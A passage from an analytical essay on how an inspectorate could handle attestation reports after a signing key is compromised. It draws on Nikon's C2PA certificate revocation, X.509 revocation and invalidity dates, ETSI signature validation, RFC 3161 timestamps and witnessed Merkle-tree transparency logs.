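Nikon applied the strict rule to its customers' pictures in 2025. On 27 August it released firmware that let its Z6III camera sign photographs as it took them, using a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Nikon aimed the service mainly at news organisations and others who needed people to trust their pictures.

Adam Horshack, a photographer, soon found a way around it. The camera can combine several exposures into one picture, and it would sign the result even if one of the exposures came from a different camera. He first got it to sign a photograph from a camera without the service. He then wrote software, which he describes in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*, that packed any digital image into Nikon's raw file format. He used it to get the camera to sign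 an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. Later that month it told registered users by email that it would invalidate all the certificates it had issued between the launch and the suspension. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reproduces the email, in which Nikon says the credentials on customers' pictures are "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance".

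heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* explains that Horshack bypassed the authenticity check by misusing the multiple exposure function. No key was stolen, so the case is closer to Mior, the attack on AMD processors in which the right chip signs a false report. But Nikon faced the same problem as an inspectorate whose key has been stolen, since a valid signature no longer distinguished genuine pictures from fakes. A cut-off date wouldn't have helped, because the same firmware introduced both the service and the flaw, so no signed photograph predated the flaw.

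Nikon's choice also went against the usual practice under the standard. C2PA says in its security guidance that software can keep validating signed records indefinitely, even if the signer's credentials are later revoked, and that a revocation can apply to only some signatures, depending on their timestamps. Nikon could be stricter because it was giving up only a few weeks of pictures from one camera model, whereas an inspectorate might be giving up years of evidence about a country.

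Even then, the revocation didn't fully work. PetaPixel reported that the available checking tools didn't look for revoked certificates by default, although Horshack's images failed once he forced the check. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. More than six months later, one tool that C2PA had certified still showed the forgery's signature as valid, another showed it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. An agreement that adopts hard revocation would also have to specify the checking software, or two member states could check the same archive with different tools and get opposite results.

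### Honest evidence, leaked keys and empty archives

The rule rejects honest evidence along with forgeries. Many of Nikon's customers had presumably taken real photographs, and they lost their proof because of a flaw they didn't cause. A host state that had kept the agreement would be in the same position. Defenders of the rule can reply that the inspectorate loses nothing it could safely have used, since it can't tell which reports are honest. That is a fair account of the inspectorate's position, but the state can no longer show that it did what the agreement asked.

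A more serious problem is that a state could use the rule to erase its own record. Suppose the report for March is genuine and shows a forbidden training run. The host state could extract the key from its own chip, post it online anonymously and claim that somebody stole it. The rule would then require rejecting every report signed with that key, including the one for March. Kotzias and colleagues noticed the opposite trick under soft revocation, where a malware publisher falsely claims that somebody stole its key so that its older programs stay valid.

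One reply is that the leak wouldn't pay. The state would lose its clean reports too, and the inspectorate could respond to the unverified months with more intrusive inspections. Whether this deters anyone depends on the size of the penalties. Let V be the cost to the state of a proven violation, U the cost of one unverified month, and n the number of months whose reports the leak wipes out. If nobody can trace the leak, the state gains by leaking whenever

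nU < V.

To deter a guilty state from leaking keys, the inspectorate has to set U, the penalty for each unverified month, to at least V/n, where V is the penalty for a proven violation and n is the number of monthly reports lost. With 30 reports, U must be at least V/30. But an honest state whose chips turn out to have a flaw also loses 30 months of reports, so its total penalty would be 30U, which is at least as harsh as the penalty for a proven violation. The inspectorate can avoid this only if it can tell a deliberate leak from somebody else's discovery of a flaw.

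Another reply is to reject only the reports that favour the host state. A state that steals its own key has reason to forge clean reports but not evidence against itself, so an incriminating report is more believable than a clean one. Under this rule, the state could not discredit incriminating reports by leaking its key, but the rule gives up the principle that no signature by a suspect key counts. It would also let a hostile power with the key frame the state, although a claim of forgery is much weaker if the inspectorate held the report before the leak.

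Under this rule, a single flaw can affect every member of an agreement, which is the drawback that should worry the agreement's designers most. If all the member states use the same model of chip, one published attack would invalidate all their archived reports on the same day. Someone outside the agreement could publish the attack, and a government that wanted the agreement to fail could pay for the research. Under the strictest version of the rule, new reports from recent Intel server processors would be as suspect as old ones until somebody replaced the hardware, because no software update prevents the cheap physical attacks on those processors.

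Defenders of the rule can answer that the published attack didn't weaken the archive, because the chips had always been open to forgery. They can also say that states should have expected this and arranged for a second, independent source of evidence. Both points are right, and the second is good advice for the next agreement, but it doesn't help states that already have years of reports and no second source.

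### Unauthenticated is not the same as worthless

A report isn't necessarily worthless when its signature can't authenticate it, but the strict view assumes it is. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from the Arizona Secretary of State's trial of C2PA that validated in January 2025 but failed validation a year later, although nobody had changed the file. They also warn that people may wrongly dismiss legitimate content when such a system is unreliable.

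A rough calculation shows how much a suspect report could still be worth. Let q be the probability that a state which violated the agreement in a given month was able to forge that month's report. Suppose that a compliant state always submits a clean report and that a violator can submit one only by forging it. Then

P(clean report | complied) / P(clean report | violated) = 1/q.

If q is 1, the ratio is 1 and the report should not change the inspectorate's estimate of compliance. If q is 0.2, the ratio is 5, and an inspectorate that thought compliance 80% likely before reading the report (odds of 4 to 1) should think it about 95% likely afterwards (20 to 1). The report may be too weak to settle the matter alone, but it is still evidence of compliance.

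More reports add little if the violation ran through the whole period. A state that had the key from the beginning could forge all 30 as easily as one, so the ratio for the full series is still about 1/q.

Nobody knows q, the chance that a violator stole the key. It is higher than the chance that an average state did, because a state planning to break the agreement has more reason to steal the key. For a well-resourced state with physical control of its chips, q could be close to 1. Rival governments would also dispute any estimate, each picking a number that suited its case.

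Rejecting everything the key signed is easier to defend as a rule than as a conclusion about the evidence. An inspectorate might reasonably decide that it can't trust itself or its members to weigh suspect reports fairly, and so exclude them all. It should then say that it has excluded the reports, without claiming that they are false.

### Applying the rule to the thirty reports

Under hard revocation, all 30 reports are rejected. The chip maker revokes the certificate on 15 July of year 3, but it enters the certificate's issue date as the revocation date, and that is earlier than any of the reports. The timestamps and log entries on reports 13 to 30 make no difference, nor does the evidence pointing to 1 October of year 2.

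If the theft happened on 1 October and the dates on the year 1 reports are true, the inspectorate has rejected 21 genuine reports to exclude nine that might be forged. If nobody ever used the stolen key, it has rejected 30 genuine reports. Either way, it has not learned that the host state did anything wrong. The inspectorate would have to mark all 30 months as unsupported by attestation and see what other evidence it has for each.

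## The view that evidence older than a cut-off date can be kept

On this view, the inspectorate should pick a cut-off date and keep every attestation report that provably existed before then, because a thief can't sign with a key before stealing it. If a report demonstrably existed in January and a thief copied the key in October, the thief didn't sign it, and the inspectorate gains nothing by rejecting it.

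Let p be the earliest time at which independent evidence shows that a report existed, c the cut-off date, and t0 the moment of the theft. The inspectorate keeps the report if

p < c.

A report that passes this test was signed no later than p, so the thief can't have signed it if c ≤ t0. If the inspectorate sets c too late, it also keeps any forgeries from between t0 and c, and if it sets c too early, it loses the genuine reports from between c and t0. Hard revocation uses the same test but sets c to the certificate's issue date, so nothing passes. Soft revocation sets a later c, which leaves older signatures valid if somebody can prove their age. That proof has to come from a source other than the signer, such as a timestamping authority or a transparency log.

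Soft revocation deals better with a guilty state that leaks its own key. If the state publishes its key in June to discredit an incriminating report from March, a June cut-off keeps the report valid as long as it has a timestamp from March. The state would then have to convince the inspectorate that the key was stolen before the report was signed. A state that had forged clean reports would argue for a later date, because a late cut-off protects the forgeries. The host state's preferred date therefore depends on what it has to hide, so the inspectorate can't correct for a bias in one direction.

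### Two dates in a revocation list

A revocation list has an entry for each revoked certificate, with a serial number, a revocation date and some optional fields. In RFC 5280, Cooper and colleagues define the revocation date as the date on which the certification authority processed the revocation. One of the optional fields, the invalidity date, gives the date on which the authority knows or suspects that somebody compromised the key, or on which the certificate became invalid for another reason. In the thirty-report example, a chip maker that followed the standard would publish:

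- revocation date: 15 July of year 3
- reason: key compromise
- invalidity date: 1 October of year 2.

Authorities reissue their lists regularly, so between October and July the chip maker would have published many lists that didn't mention this certificate. The standard allows the invalidity date to be earlier than those lists. The lists don't contradict that date, because the chip maker hadn't yet learned of the theft when it published them.

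The standard's advice against backdating applies only to the revocation date, which records when the authority revoked the certificate. If the July list gave 1 October as the revocation date, it would imply that the chip maker had revoked the certificate in October and then left it off its signed lists for nine months. An auditor reviewing the inspectorate's March decision couldn't tell whether the inspectorate had overlooked a revocation or had checked properly and found none.

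The invalidity date is the natural choice for a cut-off, but it is crude. The field holds a single date, so an authority can't use it to record that the theft happened some time between March and October. It also doesn't show whether the authority knew the date or only suspected it. Cooper and colleagues strongly encourage authorities to share the date when they have it, but they classify the field as non-critical, so software that doesn't recognise it can ignore it.

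### How the revocation date took over

Windows was one of the programs that continued to rely on the revocation date. In November 2010 Microsoft noticed errors in how Windows read the dates in revocation lists from a certification authority called UserTrust. UserTrust was following the standard by using the invalidity date field to show when people should stop trusting a certificate. Microsoft said Windows had never supported that field, although it had existed since at least 1999. It asked whether UserTrust could put that date in the revocation date field instead, as other authorities did for certificates used to sign software.

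Microsoft decides which authorities Windows trusts, so UserTrust treated the request as an order. UserTrust was still backdating revocations in August 2021. Its programmers had switched off their original code but kept it, hoping to return to the standard one day.

Microsoft's request made sense because Windows compares a program's timestamp with the revocation date. Suppose a key was stolen in October, and the authority revoked the certificate the following July, recording the October date only as the invalidity date. Windows would still accept malware that the thief had signed and timestamped in March.

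The workaround has since become part of industry rules. In 2021, the code-signing rules of the CA/Browser Forum, where certification authorities and software makers agree on common requirements, let an authority choose the revocation date to limit which programs the revocation affected. Software was supposed to keep accepting programs timestamped before that date. When one member suggested that the rules refer to the invalidity date, another pointed out that Windows didn't seem to check it.

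Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, went further in its rules for website certificates revoked after 1 October 2022. If a certificate authority determines that a key was compromised before the date on its revocation list, it should change that date to an earlier one. Mozilla acknowledges that this is an exception to RFC 5280 and explains that some software treats the revocation date as the date of first compromise.

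Mozilla's further guidance allows authorities to backdate a revocation only for key compromise. An authority may backdate the first time it lists a certificate, and it may later move the date earlier, but it should never move it later. This is a sensible precaution for websites, where few people need last year's signatures, but an inspectorate might want more flexibility. For example, it might first date a theft to 1 October and then find good evidence that the thief got access only in December. Mozilla's rule would prevent a host state from regaining a clean record by lobbying for a later date, but it would also prevent the inspectorate from restoring the genuine October and November reports.

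Under Mozilla's definition of key compromise, there may also be no cut-off date. A certificate authority has to give key compromise as the reason for revocation when it has evidence that somebody compromised the key, or when it learns of a demonstrated method that exposes the key. By that standard, a published attack like Foreshadow would compromise every affected chip, although most of the keys may never have left their chips and so have no date of theft. Anyone who proves that they hold a private key can also have every certificate for that key revoked, but the proof doesn't show when they obtained it.

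Mixing the two conventions is dangerous for an inspectorate. If the chip maker follows RFC 5280 but the inspectorate's software reads only the revocation date, the software will use 15 July as the cut-off and accept nine reports from the period when somebody probably had the key. If the chip maker backdates the revocation date to 1 October, the same software will not accept them. The software shows no error message in either case, so the agreement would have to specify both how the chip maker records a theft and which date the software reads.

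### When each certificate has to be valid

The certificate for an attestation key is usually the last in a chain. Verifiers already trust the chip maker's root key, which signs a certificate for an intermediate key, which in turn signs the certificates of individual chips. Each certificate has its own validity period, and the chip maker can revoke any of them, so a verifier has to know when each one must be valid.

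ETSI's *Electronic Signatures and Infrastructures (ESI)* (2021), a draft European standard for checking electronic signatures, allows two models for checking certificates. In the shell model, every certificate in the chain must be valid when the signature is checked. In the chain model, an authority's certificate must have been valid when the authority issued the next certificate, and the signer's must have been valid when the signer signed.

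Let Vᵢ be the period in which certificate i is valid, uᵢ the time when an authority used certificate i to issue the next one, s the time of the signature, and t the time of the check. With n certificates, the last of which belongs to the signer, the conditions are:

- shell model: t lies in every Vᵢ
- chain model: uᵢ lies in Vᵢ for each authority, and s lies in Vₙ.

Suppose the chip maker's intermediate certificate expires at the end of year 2. In August of year 3, a check under the shell model fails even if nobody ever stole the chip's key, unless the software can run the check as of an earlier date. Under the chain model, the chip's reports still pass, because the intermediate certificate was valid when the chip maker used it to certify the chip. ETSI gives Germany as an example of a country that uses the chain model.

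The chain model suits an archive that must last for years, but it depends on knowing when the authority issued each certificate. Someone who steals the intermediate key can create a certificate for a chip that doesn't exist and give it any issue date. ETSI's procedure therefore makes an exception under the chain model, so that revoking an authority's certificate affects older signatures if the reason is key compromise or is unknown, but not if it is administrative, such as a company reorganisation. Under the shell model, revocation for any reason affects older signatures.

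Whether years of reports can be kept may therefore depend on the recorded reason for revocation. Kotzias and colleagues found that certificate authorities often gave no reason or a misleading one. Treating a missing reason as a compromise is a cautious default, but a chip maker that carelessly left the field blank could then put an honest state's archive in doubt.

### ETSI's check, step by step

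ETSI's procedure gives one of three results: passed, failed or indeterminate. For example, the chip signed report 13 on 31 January of year 2, and the report received a timestamp the same day. If the inspectorate checks the report on 1 August of year 3, after the chip maker has revoked the certificate, the main steps are as follows.

1. The software checks the signature and certificate as of today. Because the certificate is on the revocation list, the provisional result is "indeterminate", with a code that means "revoked, no proof of existence".
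2. The software sets a variable called best-signature-time to today's date, or to an earlier time that the user supplies.
3. It checks the timestamp tokens on the signature. If a valid token has an earlier time, best-signature-time moves back to that time. For report 13 it moves to 31 January of year 2.
4. The software compares best-signature-time with the revocation date. If the revocation came later, the check continues. Otherwise, the result remains "indeterminate".
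5. The software checks that the timestamps are consistent with one another and that the algorithms still counted as reliable at best-signature-time. If so, the signature passes.

Report 13 passes because 31 January of year 2 is earlier than 15 July of year 3. ETSI works through a case with the same order of events, in which an authority issues a certificate, the signer signs, a timestamp follows, and the authority later revokes the certificate. The signature passes with the timestamp, but the result is indeterminate without it.

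An indeterminate result differs from a failed one because a signature with no proof of its age may still be older than the revocation, and the result can change if proof turns up. This result would suit reports 1 to 12, which the inspectorate could keep on file in case of later proof, such as a dated copy found in another member state's archive.

The software returns "failed" only if it has evidence that the signer signed after the revocation. A timestamp in the signed content can provide this evidence, because nobody can sign a timestamp that doesn't exist yet. In an attestation report, a nonce that the inspectorate generated after the revocation would do the same.

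A nonce and an outside timestamp together set the earliest and latest times at which a report could have been signed. If the inspectorate sent the nonce on the morning of 31 January and the timestamping authority issued its token that evening, the report was signed that day. The nonce and timestamp don't show whether the chip signed it or someone else did with a stolen key.

ETSI's examples of a time that the user can supply in step 2 include a date that a notary or another witness vouches for and the day the user received the document. ETSI also lets users adopt a policy of accepting the date the signer wrote in the document, but notes that this is only prima facie evidence. An inspectorate should rule out that policy, since it would let a forger choose best-signature-time. The inspectorate could reasonably use its own records of when it received documents, but the software wouldn't detect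 errors in them, because in the longer version of the procedure it uses proofs of existence from an outside archive "without additional processing".

The procedure also limits how old revocation information may be. If the user sets the limit to zero, the software accepts only information issued after the time the signature is known to have existed, so the inspectorate would wait for the next revocation list before recording its finding for the month. This helps if somebody has already reported a theft and the chip maker hasn't published the revocation yet, but it doesn't help during the compromise window.

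### Moving the cut-off along the chain

The steps above deal with a signer's certificate that the authority has revoked. If an authority's own certificate is revoked or out of date, ETSI uses a process that it calls validation time sliding. The software begins with today as the cut-off and works from the top of the chain towards the signer. At each certificate, it may move the cut-off back:

- to the revocation date, if the certificate is revoked (under the chain model, only if the reason is key compromise or unknown)
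- to the date of the latest usable revocation information, if the certificate isn't revoked but the information is too old
- to the last date on which the algorithms counted as reliable, if they no longer do.

The signature passes if there is proof that it existed by the final cut-off. For each certificate, the software may use only revocation information that was issued before the current cut-off and can be proven to have existed by then. An inspectorate that saved timestamped reports but no timestamped revocation lists could therefore still get an indeterminate result.

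This restriction can let through reports signed after the suspected theft of a chip's key. Suppose somebody also stole the chip maker's intermediate key, and the chip maker revoked the intermediate certificate on 1 April of year 3. On 15 July it revokes the chip's certificate and backdates the revocation to 1 October of year 2. The software starts with a cut-off of 1 August and moves it to 1 April when it reaches the intermediate certificate. For the chip's certificate, it can now use only revocation lists from before 1 April, and the latest of these, from 31 March, doesn't include the chip. The cut-off therefore stays at 1 April, and reports 13 to 27 all pass, including six from after the suspected theft.

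The inspectorate has a reason to leave out the later lists, since the thief could have used the intermediate key to sign false ones. But it knows about both thefts, and applying the procedure literally makes it disregard one. It would be safer to compare each report with the earliest credible date of compromise for any key in the chain.

For algorithm dates, ETSI makes a bolder assumption, that a forger can exploit a weak algorithm only after it has been officially declared unacceptable. It therefore treats the owner as in control of the key until then. This is convenient for people who have to check old contracts, but an intelligence agency that finds a weakness first could exploit it before any official announcement.

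ETSI also mentions the "very exotic case" in which somebody breaks the root key. If the user knows when the key was broken, they can start the process from that date instead of today. A chip maker's root key would be an attractive target for a state that wanted to forge attestation reports, so an inspectorate could hardly dismiss this case as exotic. It would again need to know the date.

All of these comparisons in the 2021 draft use the revocation date, and none of the validation steps calls for the invalidity date. ETSI adopted a newer version, V1.4.1, in June 2024. The table of contents of that version, *Electronic Signatures and Trust Infrastructures (ESI)*, lists the same main validation procedures and worked examples. The European Union's *List of reference standards and specifications for qualified validation services*, an annex to a 2025 regulation, cites this version for services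 that check legally recognised signatures. DIN's *Electronic Signatures and Trust Infrastructures (ESI)* (2026) makes it a German national standard. States that wanted to use the procedure would have to name the version and specify which of the two X.509 dates is the cut-off. If they only cited the standard, they could argue over the date later, when each government already knew which one favoured it.

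### Eighteen reports, nine or none

In the thirty-report example, the inspectorate could defend at least three dates as a cut-off. The last column of the table covers the same example, except that the inspectorate finds dated receipts for the year 1 reports in its own files.

| Cut-off | Reason for choosing it | Reports that pass | Total | Total with receipts for year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July, year 3 | The chip maker revoked the certificate | 13–30 | 18 | 30 |
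| 1 October, year 2 | Earliest evidence of a theft | 13–21 | 9 | 21 |
| Delivery of the chips | The flaw existed from the start | None | 0 | 0 |

The revocation date is the easiest cut-off to establish but the least useful, because it lets through every timestamped report, including the nine that a thief could have written. Moving the cut-off to 1 July, when researchers published the attack, makes no difference, because the last report dates from 30 June. Either date would catch only reports forged after the attack was published.

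With 1 October as the cut-off, the inspectorate keeps nine reports and loses nine. Supporters of the view would want this result if the date is right. A cut-off at delivery has the same effect as hard revocation.

Reports 1 to 12 stay indeterminate whichever date the inspectorate picks. They have no timestamps, so best-signature-time is the day of the check, which is later than all three cut-offs.

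Receipts would change this for the inspectorate itself if they included each file's hash. A note that the January report arrived on 31 January doesn't show that the file now in the archive is the one that arrived. With the hashes, the inspectorate could enter the dates of receipt as proof of existence, and all twelve reports would pass with a cut-off of 1 October.

Other governments would have to take the inspectorate's word for it. Because the inspectorate has already published findings based on these reports, a rival of the host state could suspect it of altering its files to avoid embarrassment. The inspectorate might then reasonably count 21 reports as sound when only nine would convince an outsider. It could record both numbers and, in future, send each report's hash to an independent party on the day the report arrives.

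If the date of the theft is uncertain, the inspectorate could also choose a cut-off by weighing the two kinds of error. Let F(p) be the probability that somebody had stolen the key by time p, L_f the cost of accepting a forged report, and L_g the cost of losing a genuine one. If the inspectorate assumes the worst, that every report from after the theft is a forgery, it should keep a report when

F(p) × L_f < (1 − F(p)) × L_g,

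which is the same as F(p) < L_g / (L_g + L_f). The probability that a theft has already happened can only rise with time, so this rule always produces a single cut-off date.

For example, suppose accepting a forgery is nine times as bad as losing a genuine report. The inspectorate should then keep reports from the period when the probability that somebody had already stolen the key was below 10%. Suppose also that it thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody stole the key at all and, with no evidence about the date, spreads that chance evenly over the 30 months. The probability reaches 10% at the end of month 15, so the inspectorate keeps only reports 13 and 14 of the 18 with timestamps. Even an inspectorate that thinks a theft is unlikely therefore keeps very few reports unless it has some evidence of when the theft would have happened.

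The nine reports that pass with a cut-off of 1 October are only as reliable as the evidence for that date. If investigators later find a forged report from this key with a timestamp of 1 May of year 2, the cut-off moves back by five months and reports 17 to 21 no longer pass, although the files and their timestamps are unchanged. ETSI's procedure, correctly applied, would have passed all five the day before the discovery, because none of its steps tests whether the revocation date is the date of the theft.

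## Timestamps, transparency logs and signatures that cannot be backdated

A cut-off date is useful only if the inspectorate can show which reports existed before it. That requires either someone other than the signer to vouch for each report's age or a signature scheme that makes backdating impossible.

### What a timestamp token contains

The usual format for timestamps is RFC 3161. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, describe an exchange of two messages between a user and a timestamping authority. For report 17 in the thirty-report example, from May of year 2, it would work like this:

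1. The inspectorate computes a hash h of the signed report and sends it to the authority, along with the name of the hash algorithm and a fresh random number.
2. The authority adds the time t from a trustworthy clock, a serial number n that it never reuses, and a code for the policy it follows.
3. The authority signs all of this with a key that it uses only for timestamps, and returns the result as a token.
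4. The inspectorate checks the authority's signature and certificate, and checks that the token contains the hash and random number it sent.

Leaving out the minor fields, the token is (h, t, n) together with Sign(sk_A, (h, t, n)), where sk_A is the authority's private key.

The authority never sees the report, only its hash. Under the standard, it may not examine the hash beyond checking its length, or name the requester in the token. This suits states, because a report may reveal what a site is doing. However, the authority therefore certifies only the time, and would timestamp a forgery as readily as a genuine report. A false report signed by the right chip, as in the Mior attack, also gets a valid timestamp.

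If the inspectorate hashes only the text of the report, the token shows that the text existed in May, but a thief could have added the signature in October. Adams and colleagues therefore have the user hash the signature. For an archive, the safest choice is to hash the whole file, including both the report and the signature.

A host state could also cheat with genuine timestamps by getting tokens for two versions of its May report, one that shows a forbidden training run and one that hides it, and deciding years later which to produce. Nobody would notice, because the authority sees only hashes and the tokens don't name the requester. The inspectorate can prevent this by requiring the state to submit the report first, then requesting the token itself.

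To check an old signature, Adams and colleagues compare the token's date with the revocation date, much as ETSI does. They add that the parties' policy can set a period within which a signer may declare the key compromised, and that a signature may not be guaranteed until this period ends. An agreement could give a host state 90 days, for instance, so that it couldn't disown an incriminating report two years later. The deadline wouldn't prevent forged clean reports, since a state that had forged them wouldn't declare a theft. It would also be hard on a state whose key really was stolen if it took a year to find out.

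### "Signed on" and "signed before"

A timestamp gives the latest time someone could have signed, but it is easily mistaken for the actual time of signing. Estonia requires residents aged 15 and over to hold a state identity card that can sign documents, and its law required each signature to establish when the person signed. *Time of signing in the Estonian digital signature scheme* (Mets and Parsovs, 2019) showed that the system had never done this.

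The official software takes its "Signed on" time from the timestamp, but the person could have signed at any earlier moment when the key and certificate existed. Other people can also add a newer timestamp while the certificate is still valid, which changes the displayed date. The signer's computer records a time too, but the signer can set that clock to anything. Mets and Parsovs suggest reading "Signed on" as "Signed before".

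Pinkas (2003), in *Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities*, writes that a properly applied timestamp proves that somebody signed while the certificate was valid. According to Mets and Parsovs, this is true only if an invalid certificate can never become valid. In Estonia it can, because a certificate is inactive until the card reaches its owner, and the authority can suspend and later reinstate it. Someone could sign during a suspension, wait for the certificate to become valid again, and then get a timestamp.

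The same thing could happen with attestation. Suppose a chip maker suspends a certificate in October while it investigates a rumoured theft, and reinstates it in December. A report signed in November would pass if it was timestamped after the reinstatement. Mets and Parsovs recommend abolishing suspension so that revocation is always final, and states could write that rule into an agreement.

In 2015 Estonia's Supreme Court treated an arrest warrant as unsigned because nobody could confirm that the judge's certificate was valid at the time of signing.

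Mets and Parsovs suggest that a signer who wants better evidence of the signing time sign the document, get a timestamp, and then immediately sign and timestamp the whole package again. The second signature covers the first timestamp, so it can't have been made before that timestamp. The inspectorate's nonce likewise shows that an attestation report wasn't signed before the nonce was issued. Estonia's phone-based signatures offer another solution, because the service provider takes part in every signature and a court can ask for its records. Just and van Oorschot proposed a similar second check at the time of signing.

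Even an exact time wouldn't show who used the key. Mets and Parsovs describe two Estonian lawsuits in which the signatures verified and the alleged signer denied making them:

- A borrower and his partner both testified that he had taken her card, found her PIN in a recipe notebook and signed as her to guarantee his loan. The court believed them, partly because the two signatures were within two minutes of each other, about as long as it takes to swap cards and sign.
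- A woman said that an acquaintance had misused her card to sign 16 loan agreements. The court held her responsible because she had handed over the card and the money had reached her account.

Mets and Parsovs note that the court in the first case could be criticised for overlooking the possibility that the couple had agreed that he would take the blame. An inspectorate would face the same difficulty if a host state and a supposed thief told matching stories. This difficulty is a practical example of Just and van Oorschot's conclusion that timestamps are necessary but not sufficient.

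### If somebody steals the timestamping key

A timestamp token is a signed statement, so it has the same weakness as the report it protects. A thief with both the attestation key and the timestamping authority's key could write a clean report for May of year 2 and issue a token for it dated 31 May. Adams and colleagues take the strict view that after the authority's key is stolen, nobody can trust any token it signed. In the thirty-report example, reports 13 to 30 would then lose the dates their timestamps had established.

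If a thief steals a timestamping authority's signing key, an audit trail of every token the authority issued may expose a backdated token that isn't on the list. This works only if the thief couldn't edit the list, so somebody outside the authority should hold a copy. Another remedy is to get tokens from two authorities, so that a forger needs both keys.

Rival states might each want to run one of the two authorities. Requiring both tokens would prevent either state from backdating a report alone, but either could then block evidence by refusing to timestamp it, or later leak its own authority's key to discredit old tokens. A better arrangement would be to have three authorities and accept tokens from any two, so that one dishonest authority could neither backdate nor block a report.

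Poor record-keeping could also make the tokens worthless. If an authority retires a key and gives an ordinary reason, such as replacement by a newer key, the older tokens remain valid. If it gives no reason, Adams and colleagues require verifiers to treat every token from that key as invalid. Since authorities often leave the reason out, an agreement should require them to give one.

### Linking records so that nobody can insert one later

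Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, then at the research company Bell Communications Research, looked for a way to avoid relying on the authority's honesty. They filed patents on their method in August 1990. In a simple version, the authority calculates a link for each new record from the link before it:

ℓₙ = H(ℓₙ₋₁ ‖ hₙ ‖ tₙ)

Here hₙ is the hash of document n, tₙ is the time, and ‖ joins the pieces end to end. If the authority later inserted a backdated report after record 500, every link from 501 onwards would change, and anyone who had kept a copy of a later link could detect the change. From 1995, Haber and Stornetta's company, Surety, printed a hash every week in *The New York Times*, so if it rewrote the records behind a printed hash, they would no longer match the newspapers held in libraries around the world.

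The protection comes from the hash function and the spare copies, so there is no secret key to steal. But checking record 500 against a hash printed after record 100,000 requires all the links in between.

A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle described in 1980, makes the check much shorter. Most transparency logs use one. Suppose a log contains eight reports, numbers 13 to 20 from the thirty-report example, with hashes h₁ to h₈. The operator combines the hashes in pairs until one is left, called the root:

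- h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), and likewise h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈
- h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄) and h₅₆₇₈ = H(h₅₆ ‖ h₇₈)
- root = H(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇₈).

The operator signs the root and publishes it. Report 17 is the fifth in the tree. To prove that it is there, the operator supplies an inclusion proof made up of three hashes: h₆, h₇₈ and h₁₂₃₄. The verifier then does the following:

1. Hash report 17 to get h₅.
2. Compute H(h₅ ‖ h₆), which gives h₅₆.
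3. Compute H(h₅₆ ‖ h₇₈), which gives h₅₆₇₈.
4. Compute H(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇₈) and compare the result with the published root.

If the computed root matches the published one, report 17 was in the tree when the operator published the root. A forger would have to break the hash function to make a different report give the same root. The verifier never sees the other seven reports. Doubling the number of entries in the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of about a million entries needs a proof of only 20 hashes.

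### Consistency proofs, split views and witnesses

An inclusion proof is about one root at one time. The operator also has to show that it hasn't changed old entries since, and it does this with a consistency proof. Suppose the inspectorate saved the root at the end of June, when the log had six entries, and wants to compare it with the August root for eight entries. The operator supplies h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈, and the inspectorate checks that

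- H(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆) equals the June root
- H(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ H(h₅₆ ‖ h₇₈)) equals the August root.

Both calculations use the same h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆, which cover the first six reports. If the operator had replaced report 17 in July, h₅₆ would be different and no set of hashes would produce both roots.

A dishonest operator can still keep two logs. It could show the inspectorate a tree with a clean report for May and another government a tree with an incriminating one. Each tree would grow properly, and every proof would pass. This is called a split view, and people discover it only by comparing roots. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove that the operator cheated.

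Witnesses make the comparison routine. A witness is an independent party that stores the log's latest size and root. When the log grows, the witness checks the consistency proof and signs the new root. Users reject any root that too few witnesses have signed.

Let n be the number of witnesses, f the largest number that might be dishonest, and q the number of signatures that users require. Any two groups of q witnesses have at least 2q − n members in common. If 2q − n > f, at least one honest witness belongs to both groups, and it won't sign two conflicting roots. q also can't exceed n − f, or the log could stop working when the dishonest witnesses refuse to sign. With seven witnesses, up to two of them dishonest, q = 5 meets both conditions.

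This partly settles who could run a log that rival states trust. If the witnesses come from enough different states, anyone could operate the log, even the host state. The operator couldn't show different histories to different governments without help from several witnesses. It could refuse to add an inconvenient report, but the inspectorate would notice the same day that it hadn't received an inclusion proof. The witnesses see only hashes and need little storage.

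The states would still have to agree on the list of witnesses, which could be difficult. The guarantee would fail if three of the seven witnesses were allies of the host state and colluded. I expect states to argue more about which witnesses count as independent than about the software.

A log by itself shows that report 17 was added before report 18, but not when either was added. The date on a root is the operator's claim unless the witnesses check it against their own clocks before signing, so the reports in the thirty-report example have both a log entry and a timestamp.

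### SCITT and Sigstore

States wouldn't have to design such a log from scratch. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, has a project called SCITT for logging signed statements about products, such as a list of the components in a program. In June 2026 the IETF published the project's main design as a proposed standard, RFC 9943. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, explain that earlier logs addressed specific problems, such as operators showing different certificates to different people, but that supply chains had no common architecture.

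In SCITT, a producer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the statement against its registration policy, adds it to the log and returns a receipt that anyone can verify later. An attestation report would fit this pattern well, since it is a signed statement from a single issuer. The registration policy could also limit each chip to one report per month, which would stop a host state from logging two versions and choosing between them later. The standard for how programs communicate with the service is not yet published and is waiting in the RFC Editor's queue, according to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page.

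Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, runs a public log called Rekor. Developers who use Sigstore get a certificate that lasts about ten minutes, sign, and throw the key away rather than keeping it for years. A timestamp then shows that they signed within those ten minutes. Version 2 of Rekor, released in October 2025, relies on separate timestamping authorities for the time, so the log establishes only its entries and their order.

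A chip could do something similar by creating a new attestation key every month, having the chip maker certify it, and erasing the old one. Someone who stole the October key could not forge signatures from the September key. But the chip maker would have to issue a new certificate for every chip every month.

### Keys that change every month

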